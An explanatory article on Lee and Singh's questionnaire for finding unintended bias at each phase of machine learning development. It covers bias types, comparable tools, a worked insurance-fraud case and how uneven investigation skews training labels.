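# Lee and Singh's questionnaire for finding unintended bias in machine learning projects

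## Why the authors chose a questionnaire

Machine learning models are programs that learn to make predictions from past data. Companies use them to help decide whom to hire, lend to or investigate, and a model can treat some groups worse than others even if nobody intended it. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh of the University of Cambridge wrote a questionnaire to help project teams find such faults. They presented it in May 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in the paper *Risk Identification Questionnaire for Detecting Unintended Bias in the Machine Learning Development Lifecycle*. A team works through the questions one phase at a time: design, data collection, feature engineering (turning raw data into inputs for the model), training, evaluation, and deployment with monitoring. Each "yes" marks a possible source of bias for later analysis. The paper also includes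 a worked case and a survey in which 86% of practitioners agreed that the questionnaire can reveal unexpected problems.

Lee and Singh use the term "unintended bias" and mostly avoid "fairness", which they think depends too much on context. Unintended bias is any feature of the data, model or process that skews outcomes in a harmful way that nobody intended, especially against already disadvantaged groups.

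The insurer Aviva, the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Microsoft funded the work. Aviva also funded Lee's doctorate, according to her University of Cambridge profile, and she worked part-time at Deloitte UK, designing AI ethics frameworks for financial firms. These ties probably explain some of the paper's interest in corporate risk procedures. The worked case comes from an unnamed insurance company. Nothing in the paper connects it to Aviva, but the insurer's funding is still relevant to judging the work.

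### What a fairness test leaves out

A fairness test is a formula that compares a model's results across groups. One well-known test, equality of opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the model must recognise the same share of the people who merit a positive answer in every group. Dozens of such tests exist, as Lee notes in her 2022 doctoral thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, and many are mathematically incompatible. Even a team that has chosen one learns only the size of the gap between groups, not its cause.

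*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two invented cases to show why the cause of a bias matters. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more images of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves on women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it favours men. He also adds many more records of women, but sees no change. The extra data helped the smile detector because it had too few images of women, whereas the hiring model already had plenty of data, but its ratings recorded people's opinions of candidates rather than their actual qualifications.

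The same paper puts this in symbols. $X$ and $Y$ are the ideal features and labels for a whole population (in hiring, $Y$ is real qualification). A sampling function $s$ picks the people who end up in the data set, and two more functions, $r$ and $t$, turn the ideal features and labels into the ones actually recorded. Collecting more data changes $s$ but not $r$ or $t$. This is why more images fixed the smile detector, whose fault was in $s$, but more records could not fix the hiring model, whose fault was in $t$.

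The hiring model could even pass some fairness tests while reproducing the raters' prejudice. If a test treats the raters' verdicts as the truth, a model that copies those verdicts equally well for men and women will have equal true positive rates for both.

### Six types of bias

Suresh and Guttag sort the sources of harm into six types, which arise at different points in the development of a model. Lee and Singh took over all six:

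- Historical bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the values the model ought to reflect. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that mirrored the facts would show almost nothing but men.
- Representation bias means too few examples of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse on Indian pictures of bridegrooms.
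- Measurement bias comes from a recorded feature or label that is a poor proxy for the real quantity, often poorer for some groups than for others. Arrests serve as a proxy for crime, but police make more arrests in the communities they watch most closely.
- Aggregation bias occurs when a single model serves groups that differ in how inputs relate to outcomes. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, vary in complex ways with ethnicity and gender, so one model of complications may suit nobody very well.
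- Evaluation bias lies in unsuitable test data or an unsuitable measure of success. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so systems that failed on them could still score well.
- Deployment bias appears when people use or interpret a model in ways that do not match its purpose. Tools that predict reoffending, for instance, can end up helping judges to set the length of a sentence.

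A project can have several of these biases at once, and the types can be hard to tell apart. For example, representation bias can occur even when the sample matches the population, because a group that makes up 5% of both may still be too small for the model to learn from. Identifying the type still narrows down the possible fixes. Historical and measurement bias arise in $r$ and $t$, so more data will not fix them. Deployment bias arises in the step from prediction to decision, which often depends on a person whom the developers never modelled.

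Suresh and Guttag discuss cases, but Lee and Singh point out that the framework includes no general method for a team to find out which types of bias its own project has.

### Where the tools were missing

To show that nobody else had supplied one either, Lee and Singh compared existing work with ISO 31000, an international standard that sets out a general risk management process for organisations. They preferred it to standards for information security or software because biased models also concern legal and reputational risk teams. The table follows Lee and Singh's eight parts. Two of the labels are their own. They use "impact assessment" for ISO 31000's "risk evaluation" and "risk mitigation" for its "risk treatment".

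| Part of the process | Methods available | What Lee and Singh found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope, context, criteria | Case studies in criminal justice, health care and mortgage lending | Practitioners struggle to adapt them to other uses, such as chatbots |
| 2. Risk identification | Frameworks of bias types | No practical tool that applies them |
| 3. Risk analysis | Fairness tests and toolkits | Shortcomings in function and usability |
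| 4. Impact assessment | Studies of trade-offs and long-term effects; data protection impact assessments | Many competing methods |
| 5. Risk mitigation | "De-biasing" of data, training or predictions | Non-technical remedies, and help in choosing a remedy |
| 6. Logging and reporting | Model cards and datasheets | Extra steps to get from the record to the risk |
| 7. Communication and consultation | Work on accountability and stakeholder engagement | Studies of how to communicate risk |
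| 8. Monitoring and review | Software that tracks metrics; checklists | Agreement on which risks to track in the first place |

Risk identification means finding and describing possible risks before measuring, ranking or treating them, so missing a risk at this stage undermines the later steps. A team that does not know which type of bias its project has cannot sensibly choose between retraining the people who label its data, collecting more varied data and adjusting the model's predictions.

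Lee and Singh discuss fairness tests under identification in their text but list them under analysis in their table. A reader who counts these tests as identification will consider the table's second row half full. Lee and Singh reply that a test does not explain the unfairness it finds, and that finding some sources of bias, such as the blind spots of the crowd-workers who help produce the data, requires a qualitative method.

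Fairness toolkits, software packages that compute these tests and sometimes adjust the model or data, do not solve this problem. In a separate 2021 study of open-source toolkits, Lee and Singh reported that practitioners found them hard to understand and to adapt to their own cases. The toolkits also covered only part of the development lifecycle and gave little guidance on what to do about a bad result.

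The paper mentions two more specific standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 24027 on bias in AI systems, as "under development". Both have since appeared, 24027 as a technical report in November 2021 and 23894 in February 2023. An organisation that sets up a bias review today should read them alongside ISO 31000. A related BSI document, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, covers mitigation techniques, which are used at a later step.

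### Why not a checklist?

Checklists for fairness already existed in 2021, and Lee and Singh explain why they did not write another. They define a checklist as a short list of known, concrete actions that people use to verify that they have done each one. They cite Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto*, which recommends a single page of minimum necessary steps, and research on aviation and surgery in which ambiguous items often cause failure. A good item makes clear who should do what, and when. Their conference poster, *Risk identification questionnaire for unintended bias in machine learning development lifecycle*, gives the example of checking the licence permissions of an open-source toolkit.

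Nobody can write an item for "detect bias" in the style of a pilot's pre-flight checklist, because researchers disagree on how to detect it. A checklist should also put the most important matters first, and a team cannot rank risks it has not yet found. Both points seem right, but they count against pre-flight-style checklists, and the best-known fairness checklist is of a different kind.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed the checklist in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through interviews and two rounds of workshops. Their draft for the workshops covered six stages of a system's life, with six to fourteen items for each. Lee and Singh object that the final checklist is six pages long, lists activities ("undertake user testing") and follows no framework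 of bias types. Their own questions concern conditions, such as whether human judgment affects any recorded feature. The two tools do differ in content, but they are closer in purpose than Lee and Singh allow. Madaio and colleagues wanted to prompt discussion, and found their best precedent in structural engineering, where a checklist makes sure that the right people have met and discussed risks that may not be known in advance.

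They also criticise yes-or-no questions, the format that Lee and Singh went on to adopt. They observe that most AI ethics checklists consist of such questions, which present a hard decision as a "deceptively simple compliance process". Lee and Singh's questions are open only in that a "yes" begins an inquiry instead of ending it, as a tick on a checklist does. A hurried team can still answer "no" to every question. The argument for doing more than verification is strong, but it does not by itself favour yes-or-no questions.

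Documentation templates are closer to open questions. Model cards have prompts for recording how a model performs under different conditions, including across cultural and demographic groups. Datasheets have similar prompts for a data set's characteristics and recommended uses. Lee and Singh value both as records that may lead someone to an unexpected risk, but readers must infer the risk themselves. If a datasheet recorded that every photograph in a collection came from one country, a reader would still have to recognize this as representation bias and ask whom it will hurt.

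### Was it the first of its kind?

Lee and Singh state that, to their knowledge, no other questionnaire applied a framework of bias types to find unintended bias at each stage of the lifecycle. The claim is narrow, and their survey of earlier work gives "indicative examples" rather than the results of a systematic search.

Lee and Singh's table leaves out at least one similar tool. *Building Fair and Transparent Machine Learning via Operationalized Risk Management* (Ahmed, Colclough and First, 2019) described a system that the analytics firm QuantumBlack had built for its own project teams. The system held a library of over 100 risks, each attached to the task during which it tends to arise and accompanied by advice on mitigation. One risk listed under data profiling was that a model may infer a sensitive attribute, such as race, from other features after the team has removed it. QuantumBlack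 therefore had a practical tool for identifying bias across the lifecycle two years before the questionnaire. Lee and Singh's claim to novelty still holds, because QuantumBlack's library listed risks instead of questions, did not sort them by bias type and ran on an internal web app. But the gap they describe was smaller than their table suggests. Ahmed and colleagues had also found in their user research that practitioners mainly wanted advice on overcoming risks, more than questions to help them think of risks, which weakens the case for a questionnaire.

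Fujitsu's patent *Bias mitigation in machine learning pipeline* is closer still to Lee and Singh's questionnaire. It describes software that displays questions, each of which checks for a bias in one development phase. The user answers, with yes or no if the question allows it. Simple if-then rules or a trained set of decision trees then convert the answers into a list of likely biases, with suggested remedies. The patent also cites Suresh and Guttag's framework. Fujitsu filed it on 11 May 2020, a year before the AIES conference, but US applications normally become public eighteen months after filing, so this one probably became public in November 2021. Lee and Singh almost certainly could not have read it. They could have read *Biases in AI Systems*, a survey for practitioners by the patent's two inventors, Srinivasan and Chander (2021), with a few weeks to spare.

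The most serious challenge to the novelty claim is *Bias Self-Assessment*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It supplies questions for each bias, groups the biases by project stage and names Suresh and Guttag among its sources. Lee and Singh describe their own tool in almost the same way, although the guide is currently about health research. It covers 22 biases, according to the accompanying *About This Guide*. The guide is undated, but its introduction, *Responsible Research Practices Self-Assessment*, deals with research on the COVID-19 pandemic and its recent sources are from 2020, so the guide may well have come first. If it did, the novelty claim is wrong as worded, however honestly Lee and Singh made it.

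Such tools were still needed after the paper appeared. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, found that work on AI bias still concentrated on computational factors and neglected human and systemic ones. The Turing Institute has since extended its self-assessment beyond health. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) includes a version for civil servants, with a map of biases across the lifecycle. In the institute's online *Bias Mitigation* guide, a team learns which biases matter at a given stage, considers how its own project is exposed, and then chooses remedies and records them. Lee and Singh, by contrast, had left the choice of remedy to later steps of risk management.

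The successor with the most questions comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Responsible AI Question Bank*, by Sung Une Lee (not Michelle Lee), Perera and colleagues (2024), collects 245 questions in 26 risk categories and maps them to phases of development. It covers bias alongside other principles such as transparency and accountability. Lee, Perera and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions risk a checkbox mentality, much as Madaio and colleagues had warned four years earlier.

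## Completing the questionnaire phase by phase

### Who answers, and when

Lee and Singh let an organisation choose who runs the questionnaire. The team that builds the model can do it, with input from colleagues such as legal risk staff. So can an internal audit or model validation team, or an outside assessor hired for an independent view of the model's ethical risks. The paper does not compare these three options.

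The development team knows the system best. Its members know which fields contain hand-typed data and why they dropped a variable, which an outsider has to learn from interviews. But the team also made the choices under review and usually wants the model released. An internal auditor is more detached but still works for the same employer, and an outside firm may hope for repeat business.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that the people who collect data often work in a different unit, or even a different institution, from those who build the model. An engineer who answers the data collection questions alone is therefore partly guessing. A reasonable compromise is for the builders to draft the answers, data collectors and users of the model to correct the parts they know, and somebody who did not build the model to challenge the result.

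Lee and Singh place the questionnaire before risk analysis but don't say when in the project to complete it. In her thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, Lee puts methods for identifying bias risks in the test phase. By then a team can answer most sections from evidence, but if the labels turn out to be bad, it has to relabel the data and train again. The Alan Turing Institute advises users of its self-assessment to consider every bias at the start and return to each one at the relevant stage. The same approach would suit Lee and Singh's questionnaire. A team could go through all seven sections at the start, mark what it cannot yet answer, and finish each section as the data, test results and deployment plan become available. The deployment section needs another review after some months of use, because people may start using the model differently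 even if the model hasn't changed.

### What a "yes" means

The first section sets out the context. In later sections, a "yes" marks a possible bias in that phase, which then goes through analysis, impact assessment and mitigation. A "yes" does not establish that the model harms anyone. For example, a lender that answers "yes" to the question about small subgroups should measure the model's errors for those groups, but it may find no problem.

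The questionnaire has no score or ranking. Lee and Singh argue that nobody can weight a risk before understanding the bias and its impact, which happens in later steps, although some practitioners in their survey wanted a score anyway. Counting the "yes" answers would be a poor substitute. If interviewers' ratings are stricter at one office than at another, that can lead to a "yes" in two sections, while a far worse flaw may lead to only one. Totals are therefore unsuitable for setting a pass mark or comparing two projects.

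A team that has twelve "yes" answers and only two weeks for analysis has to decide which risks to analyse first. It should rank them in a separate document and leave the original list intact, so that an auditor can tell whether the team missed a risk or found it and thought it minor.

### Sections A to G

The paper prints seven questions, all from sections C and D. For the other five sections, it describes the purpose but doesn't print the questions. Anyone running a real review will need the full set, which Lee and Singh put in the paper's supplementary materials and in a GitHub repository called bias_in_lifecycle.

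In **Section A, background information**, the team describes the good the model could do and the harm its mistakes could cause, and to whom. This section is not linked to a type of bias. During the impact assessment, the team can turn its answers into things to measure, such as the percentage of false positives in a marginalised group.

**Section B, design**, covers historical bias. If a field has a documented record of discrimination, as employment does, even a model trained on accurate data will repeat it. The team also considers which inequalities could justify a difference in the model's outcomes. That question needs more than a yes or no answer, and it is probably the best reason to involve legal staff. Section B also seems to set the groups used in later sections, because the question on sample size (C.5) refers back to the subgroups in B.1. If a team forgets a group here, it might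 not check later whether the data include enough people from that group.

The seven published questions, slightly reworded, come next:

| Question | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|
| **C. Data collection (representation bias)** | |
| C.1 Does the marketing, targeting or data collection strategy bring in an unrepresentative sample? | A mortgage company advertises in majority-white neighbourhoods; a recruiting firm is active only at top universities |
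| C.2 Does human judgment affect any recorded feature? | An interviewer's scores for job candidates |
| C.3 Does any recorded feature come from a third party's data set or model? | Credit scores from a specialist agency; an open data set of university rankings |
| C.4 Are any actual outcomes unknown? | Whether rejected loan applicants would have defaulted |
| C.5 Is the sample too small for any subgroup of interest? | Only 1% of applicants are Native Americans |
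| **D. Feature engineering (measurement bias)** | |
| D.1 Does the measurement of an input or of the target outcome differ between groups? | Police patrol high-minority neighbourhoods more often, which raises arrest rates |
| D.2 Does data quality differ between groups? | Schools in poor districts keep worse records of student performance |

A question can reveal a different type of bias from the one named in its section heading. C.2 is listed under representation bias, but an interviewer's opinion in a recorded feature is a measurement problem. Lee and Singh write elsewhere in the paper that this question "detects data measurement biases". In the notation of the 2019 framework, the heading points to the sampling function $s$, but the fault is in $r$ or $t$, so a team that relied on the heading might collect more interview scores without fixing the problem. C.4 could reveal either type of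 bias. A lender that leaves rejected applicants out of its data has a skewed sample, whereas one that records them all as defaulters has false labels.

The answer to C.1 also depends on which population the respondent has in mind. In their revised framework, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), Suresh and Guttag observe that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that thirty-year-old data from Boston will probably not match the city's current population. A team with good Boston data could truthfully answer "no" to C.1 and then launch in Indianapolis. The team should record beside its answer where and on whom it intends to use the model.

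The two printed questions in section D do not cover one kind of measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag describe proxies that fail because the method of measurement varies between groups, which D.1 covers, or because its accuracy varies, which D.2 roughly covers. But a proxy can also be too simple for the thing it represents. A college that defines a successful student by grade point average ignores other signs of success, which may be more common in some groups than in others. The answer to both questions could still be "no", because every grade could come from the same process and be equally accurate. The full questionnaire may address this, since the developer in the worked case did report an imperfect target.

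**Section E, model build and training**, covers aggregation bias. Using a single model assumes that the chance of an outcome given the recorded inputs, $p(Y' \mid X')$, is the same in every group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. General language tools misread the posts because some emojis and hashtags had local meanings and some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper. The researchers learned this by hiring people from the community to interpret the posts. A developer who had only the data could have answered "no" on aggregation bias in good faith.

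**Section F, model evaluation**, covers whether the team has fitted the model too closely to one measure of success, such as accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues recall a well-known dispute over a US model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. The developers replied that roughly the same percentage of black and white defendants with the same score reoffended. A model cannot in practice meet both standards at once, so a "no" in this section is not very informative unless the team adds which measure it used and who chose it.

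**Section G, productionisation and monitoring**, covers deployment bias. The paper's examples are human feedback that reinforces the model's errors and outside changes, such as a new policy. Suresh and Guttag represent this phase with a function $h$, which produces the real decision from the model's prediction, the new case and any other available information. A study they cite followed risk assessment tools in Kentucky and found that evaluating the tools in isolation had created unrealistic expectations. Developers seldom control $h$, so Section G should not go to them alone.

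### How an answer can mislead

The answering rule defines only what "yes" means, so a "no" after a month of checking looks the same on the form as a "no" from someone who did not know where to look. A mistaken "no" is also more dangerous than a mistaken "yes", because it ends the inquiry instead of leading to some unneeded analysis. Some survey respondents thought that bias did not concern them because their models used no personal data. People who believe that will probably answer "no" to every question.

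ROBINS-I, a form medical researchers use to judge bias in studies that did not assign treatments at random, offers a partial remedy. It allows the answers "probably yes" and "probably no", and *Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I* shows that it also has a column headed "support for judgement". A project team could copy both features and add a "not known" answer with the same consequences as "yes". This would not prevent hasty answers. In ROBINS-I, a reviewer who answers "no" or "probably no" to the first question on confounding can skip the rest of that topic, so one careless answer can hide several problems.

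A team can also say "yes" to everything. Some "yes" answers are unavoidable. Any lender that turns people down has unknown outcomes (C.4), most use credit scores from an agency (C.3), and if a loan officer's opinion is in the file then C.2 is a "yes" as well. But an anxious team may flag every item so that nobody can accuse it of missing one, and analysts then can't use the answers to narrow down the risks. The remedy is to require, with each "yes", a sentence that names the feature, the group and how the harm would come about. For example, an analyst can test the claim "C.2: branch staff score applicants' 'reliability', and may mark down people who speak poor English".

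The questionnaire is hardest to complete well for the person who built the model. Someone who chose grade point average as the label presumably thought it a fair measure of success, and will still think so when filling in section D. A second respondent helps with this more than extra care does. The two can answer separately and then compare, and each disagreement shows where one of them lacks information or takes something for granted. Lee and Singh report no test of whether different people give the same answers for the same model, so an organisation that uses the questionnaire should expect answers to differ.

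### Evidence to keep beside each answer

An auditor who receives a completed questionnaire needs some way to check it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh's paper is useful here, although as two of its three authors also wrote the questionnaire it is no independent endorsement. They took their approach from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision and not whether it was the right one. They want organisations to keep records throughout a system's life so that others can review it in the same way. They did not design these records for the questionnaire, but most of them match a section easily:

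| Section | Records an auditor can request, after Cobbe and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A. Background | The system's aims and rationale; what it replaces; board minutes and consultants' reports that discuss it |
| B. Design | Impact assessments, including who carried them out, whose advice they took and what changed as a result |
| C. Data collection | Where the data came from; a datasheet; collection methods that the team considered and rejected |
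| D. Feature engineering | Which proxies the team chose and why; how it filled in missing values |
| E. Training | How the team selected training data; the approaches it tried and discarded; model settings |
| F. Evaluation | How the team defined success and fairness; test results; a model card |
| G. Deployment | Staff training and operating procedures; logs of inputs and outputs; what users see; follow-up checks on decisions |

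For section G, Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from the written procedure. If a manual requires staff to review every case the model flags, an auditor should ask how long they spend on each and how often they overrule the model.

Records are sometimes missing because staff never thought to write something down, not because anyone is concealing it. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". Reading the questionnaire early can help a team avoid it, since the questions show which decisions someone will later ask about. An auditor who finds no record to support a "no" should treat the answer as "not known".

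Keeping everything is a mistake too. A reviewer may not find the relevant page among thousands, and detailed logs of decisions about people create privacy risks. Cobbe and colleagues recommend records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. For most answers, that probably means a short reason, the name of the person who gave it, the date and a reference to one or two documents. A "no" needs at least as much support as a "yes", because nobody will look at it again later.

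### What the six types leave out

Suresh and Guttag published the revised version of their framework in October 2021, five months after the AIES conference, and added a seventh type of bias, learning bias. It arises when a choice about how to train the model widens the gap in performance between different examples in the data. In the notation, the fault is in how the team optimises the learned function $f$, even if $s$, $r$ and $t$ are sound.

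They give two examples. Differential privacy is a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. It also reduces the influence of under-represented data, so the model performs worse on that data. Pruning, which makes a model smaller, can have a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features and loses more of the rest.

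Such choices belong in section E, but that section is about aggregation bias. Other sections may catch the problem indirectly. C.5 could flag the small group, and section F could reveal the difference between groups if the team tests the final model on each one separately. But suppose a team has enough data on a minority for its full-sized model, answers "no" to C.5, tests the model, and then prunes it to fit on a phone. The "no" is then no longer correct. Comparing each group's error rates before and after every such change would catch most of what the questionnaire misses here.

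The step between a model's score and a decision has no section of its own either. Suresh and Guttag treat this step, post-processing, as a separate stage in which a team makes choices such as the score above which a lender approves a loan. That cut-off determines how many deserving applicants the lender refuses. The choice of cut-off could belong in section F or G, and if different people complete those sections, each may leave it to the other.

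Cobbe, Lee and Singh reviewed several descriptions of the machine learning process, including Suresh and Guttag's, and found that they omitted important matters before data collection and after deployment: procurement, impact assessments, the consequences of decisions, and audit. Section A of the questionnaire partly makes up for this by starting with the model's possible effects. However, none of the seven sections is about procurement, although many organisations buy their models.

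### Answering for a bought-in model

A bank that rents a model for scoring loan applicants can complete section A and most of section B, since it knows its own business and customers. It can answer section G because its own staff use the scores. For section F, it can run past applications through the model and compare errors between groups. Sections C, D and E concern choices that the supplier made, perhaps years ago and for other clients, and the bank may be unable to find out about them. If so, it can see a gap between groups but not the cause, like a team that has only a fairness test.

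C.3 is about features that come from a third party, such as an agency's credit score used in the bank's own model. It only partly covers a model that comes entirely from a supplier, because a "yes" records where the model came from but gives no information about the supplier's data.

The bank is still responsible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Ten Questions on AI Risk*, a guide for businesses, warns that companies that use such systems without developing them become responsible for overseeing and controlling them. But suppliers may not cooperate. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

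Lee and Singh recommend that buyers secure a means of auditing suppliers or compelling them to provide information. Buyers should do this before signing, when they have the most leverage, and sections C to E would make a good annex to the tender. Lee and Singh also point to "FactSheets", in which the provider of a model records its test results for customers. These are better than nothing, but the provider writes them itself, and good overall results may hide poor ones for the groups that the buyer serves. If the supplier will not answer a question, the buyer should enter "not known" and pass the item on to analysis as it would a "yes". If most of the answers in sections C to E are "not known", the buyer may decide to look for another supplier.

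## A worked case: an insurance fraud model

Lee and Singh tried the questionnaire on a model that predicts which insurance claims are fraudulent. They interviewed the model's developer and published a shortened paraphrase of the answers, leaving out anything that might identify the developer or the company. They say the developer provided all the content without their help. Lee and Singh wrote the suggested responses themselves, and they do not report whether the company acted on any of them. The case therefore shows which risks a developer can think of when answering the questions, but not whether the model harmed anyone.

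### From answers to actions

| Section | The developer's answer | Lee and Singh's response |
|---|---|---|
| A. Background | Catching fraud lowers premiums and keeps money from criminals. False alarms make honest people feel persecuted, and some may withdraw their claims | Measure claim costs, fraudulent money withheld, processing time and false positives in marginalised groups |
| B. Design | Critics often accuse crime detection of racial or religious bias. Low income alone should not raise suspicion, but low income plus a claim for an expensive watch may | Compare errors by race and faith, or by region if those data are missing. Compare errors by income, allowing for the size of the claim relative to income |
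| C. Data collection | Claim handlers enter most of the data and may misjudge people who speak poor English. Suppliers collect some features. Claims nobody investigated count as honest. Proven fraud "rarely exceeds 2%" | Check handlers' entries for bias; retrain staff or hire speakers of other languages. Ask suppliers how they collect data. Look back for missed frauds. Consider oversampling |
| D. Feature engineering | Features built on past fraud intelligence may be biased. Geography may act as a proxy for race or nationality. The model predicts which claims deserve investigation, not which are fraudulent | Check whether features are valid and whether they correlate with race, religion, gender or disability. Train on confirmed frauds and investigation results as well |
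| E. Training | One model covers many kinds of fraud with different causes | Consider separate models for kinds that differ enough |
| F. Evaluation | A false positive annoys a customer; a false negative costs money. The main measure may reward flagging unusual claims | Weight the two errors by business function. Use several measures, including one for discrimination |
| G. Deployment | Investigators' decisions feed back into the model and may reinforce its biases. Staff review outside changes by hand | Review the feedback, including whether investigators trust the model too readily. Automate monitoring. Retrain both investigators and model often |

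Some of the best responses are staffing changes that no fairness toolkit would offer, such as hiring claim handlers who speak other languages. But new staff would improve only new records. The old entries would stay in the training data, so the team would also need to find out which fields depend on a conversation with the claimant and test the model without them.

The income check is weaker. Lee and Singh would compare the model's errors across income levels while controlling for the ratio of claim to income, which treats a high ratio as a fair reason for suspicion. Someone on a low income who claims for an inherited watch has a high ratio, and comparing them only with other high-ratio claimants hides the extra scrutiny they get. The team should compare errors both with and without the control. Others share this developer's suspicion of poor people with expensive possessions. Goldar, Sandve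 and Jullum (2026) studied money laundering through claims at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind, where Goldar works. Their paper, *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, reports that goods worth too much for the customer's income are a typical reason for a report to the authorities.

The developer also describes false positives in two different ways. In section A, a false positive can make an honest person feel persecuted and give up a valid claim. In section F, it is "a sub-optimal customer experience", weighed against a financial loss to the company. A team that chose the model's cut-off from section F alone would probably give too little weight to false positives. It should also consider the harms from section A when evaluating the model.

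### How uneven investigation creates a gap

The most serious problem in the developer's answers is that claims nobody investigated count as honest. The insurer Fremtind, for example, settles 99.9% of its claims without an investigation, according to Goldar and colleagues. If investigators look harder at one group, they find more of its fraud, and the training data make that group look more dishonest.

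The following invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from urban customers and 1,000 from rural ones, and 20 in each group are fraudulent. It investigates 40% of the urban claims and 10% of the rural claims, chosen at random, and detects every fraudulent claim it investigates.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real frauds | 20 | 20 |
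| Claims investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Frauds recorded, on average | 8 | 2 |
| Frauds recorded as honest claims | 12 | 18 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The recorded rates differ fourfold although the two groups are equally honest. The gap comes only from investigation.

As with the hiring model trained on prejudiced ratings, a fairness test that relies on these labels can easily miss the problem. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly would flag only the 8 urban and 2 rural frauds on record. It would pass the test, with a measured true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, but it would have found only 40% of the actual urban frauds and 10% of the rural ones. Someone may notice that it flags four times as many urban claims, but the recorded fraud rates seem to justify the difference.

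Real models produce scores rather than reproducing the labels perfectly. Let $p$ be the true chance that a claim is fraudulent and $r$ the share of claims from that customer's group that the insurer investigates. If the insurer selects claims at random within each group, the chance that a claim is recorded as fraudulent is $r \times p$, and a model that can tell the groups apart learns to predict this value. A claim with a true 10% chance of fraud then scores 4% if it is urban and 1% if it is rural. If the insurer investigates every claim that scores above 2%, urban customers face investigation once their true risk passes 5%, and rural customers only once it passes 20%. The model would still pass a calibration test, which checks, for example, whether 4% of the claims scored at 4% are recorded as fraudulent, because its scores match the recorded labels in both groups.

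Comparing true positive rates would work better on this second model. The recorded frauds are a random sample of each group's frauds, so the test would show that the model catches more of the urban ones. But this relies on choosing claims to investigate at random, and investigators normally choose claims that look suspicious. The recorded frauds are then mostly of familiar kinds, and the test shows little about other kinds.

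In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study the same problem in medicine, where models are trained on hospital data that counts untested patients as healthy and some groups get fewer tests than others. They show that unequal testing causes no gap in performance if the groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease, since the model then cannot tell them apart, but they consider this unlikely in practice. In the insurance example, a postcode would be enough to separate urban from rural customers. The developer raised uninvestigated claims in section C and geography in section D, but the two risks need to be analysed together, because the geographical features can let uneven investigation affect the scores.

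An insurer that knows its investigation rates can correct the figures in the example by dividing by those rates. Both 8 ÷ 0.4 and 2 ÷ 0.1 give 20. This works only if the insurer records "investigated and found honest" separately from "never investigated" and randomly chooses which claims to investigate.

Without random selection, the correction is harder. A model trained only on investigated claims may fail on the rest. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) warn of the same problem with models trained only on tested patients. Their method starts with the tested patients, estimates the missing labels, and retrains repeatedly while allowing for each person's chance of being tested. It reduced bias between groups in simulations and in a sepsis task using clinical data. But it cannot learn about people who had no chance of being tested, so an insurer that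 never investigates some kinds of claim could not rely on it either.

### Learning about claims nobody investigated

Lee and Singh advise the team to look back for missed frauds but do not explain how to choose which old claims to reopen. For new claims, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) propose in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that insurers choose partly at random which ones to investigate. In one simulation, each claim had two characteristics between 0 and 1, and the risk of fraud depended on a separate weight for each. An insurer that always investigated the highest-scoring claim kept choosing claims with both characteristics at 1. From those claims, the insurer could learn only the sum of the two weights, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on wrong values. When a claim's chance of selection was proportional to its score, the estimates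 settled around the true values. The evidence comes only from simulations, and the method requires investigators to spend time on claims that look honest, which may annoy the customers who made them.

Both authors of the questionnaire have since returned to missing outcomes. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, consider companies that make one decision after another and train on the results. They concentrate on three kinds of uncertainty:

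- Model uncertainty concerns whether a better model exists than the current one.
- Prediction uncertainty is doubt about an individual case, and is often greater for groups with little data.
- Feedback uncertainty arises because the company's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

Question C.4, with its example of rejected loan applicants, asks only whether some outcomes are unknown. The 2026 paper goes further and gives those outcomes a value. Let $d$ be 1 if a bank makes a loan and 0 if it refuses, and let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. With a possible gain $g$ and loss $l$, the value of a decision is

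$$u = d\,\bigl(yg - (1-y)l\bigr) + (1-d)\,\bigl((1-y)g - yl\bigr).$$

The first part is the profit or loss on loans the bank makes. The second counts refusing a good customer as a loss and refusing a bad one as a gain. A bank that assumes every refused applicant would have defaulted sets $y = 0$ throughout the second part, so refusals never appear as losses.

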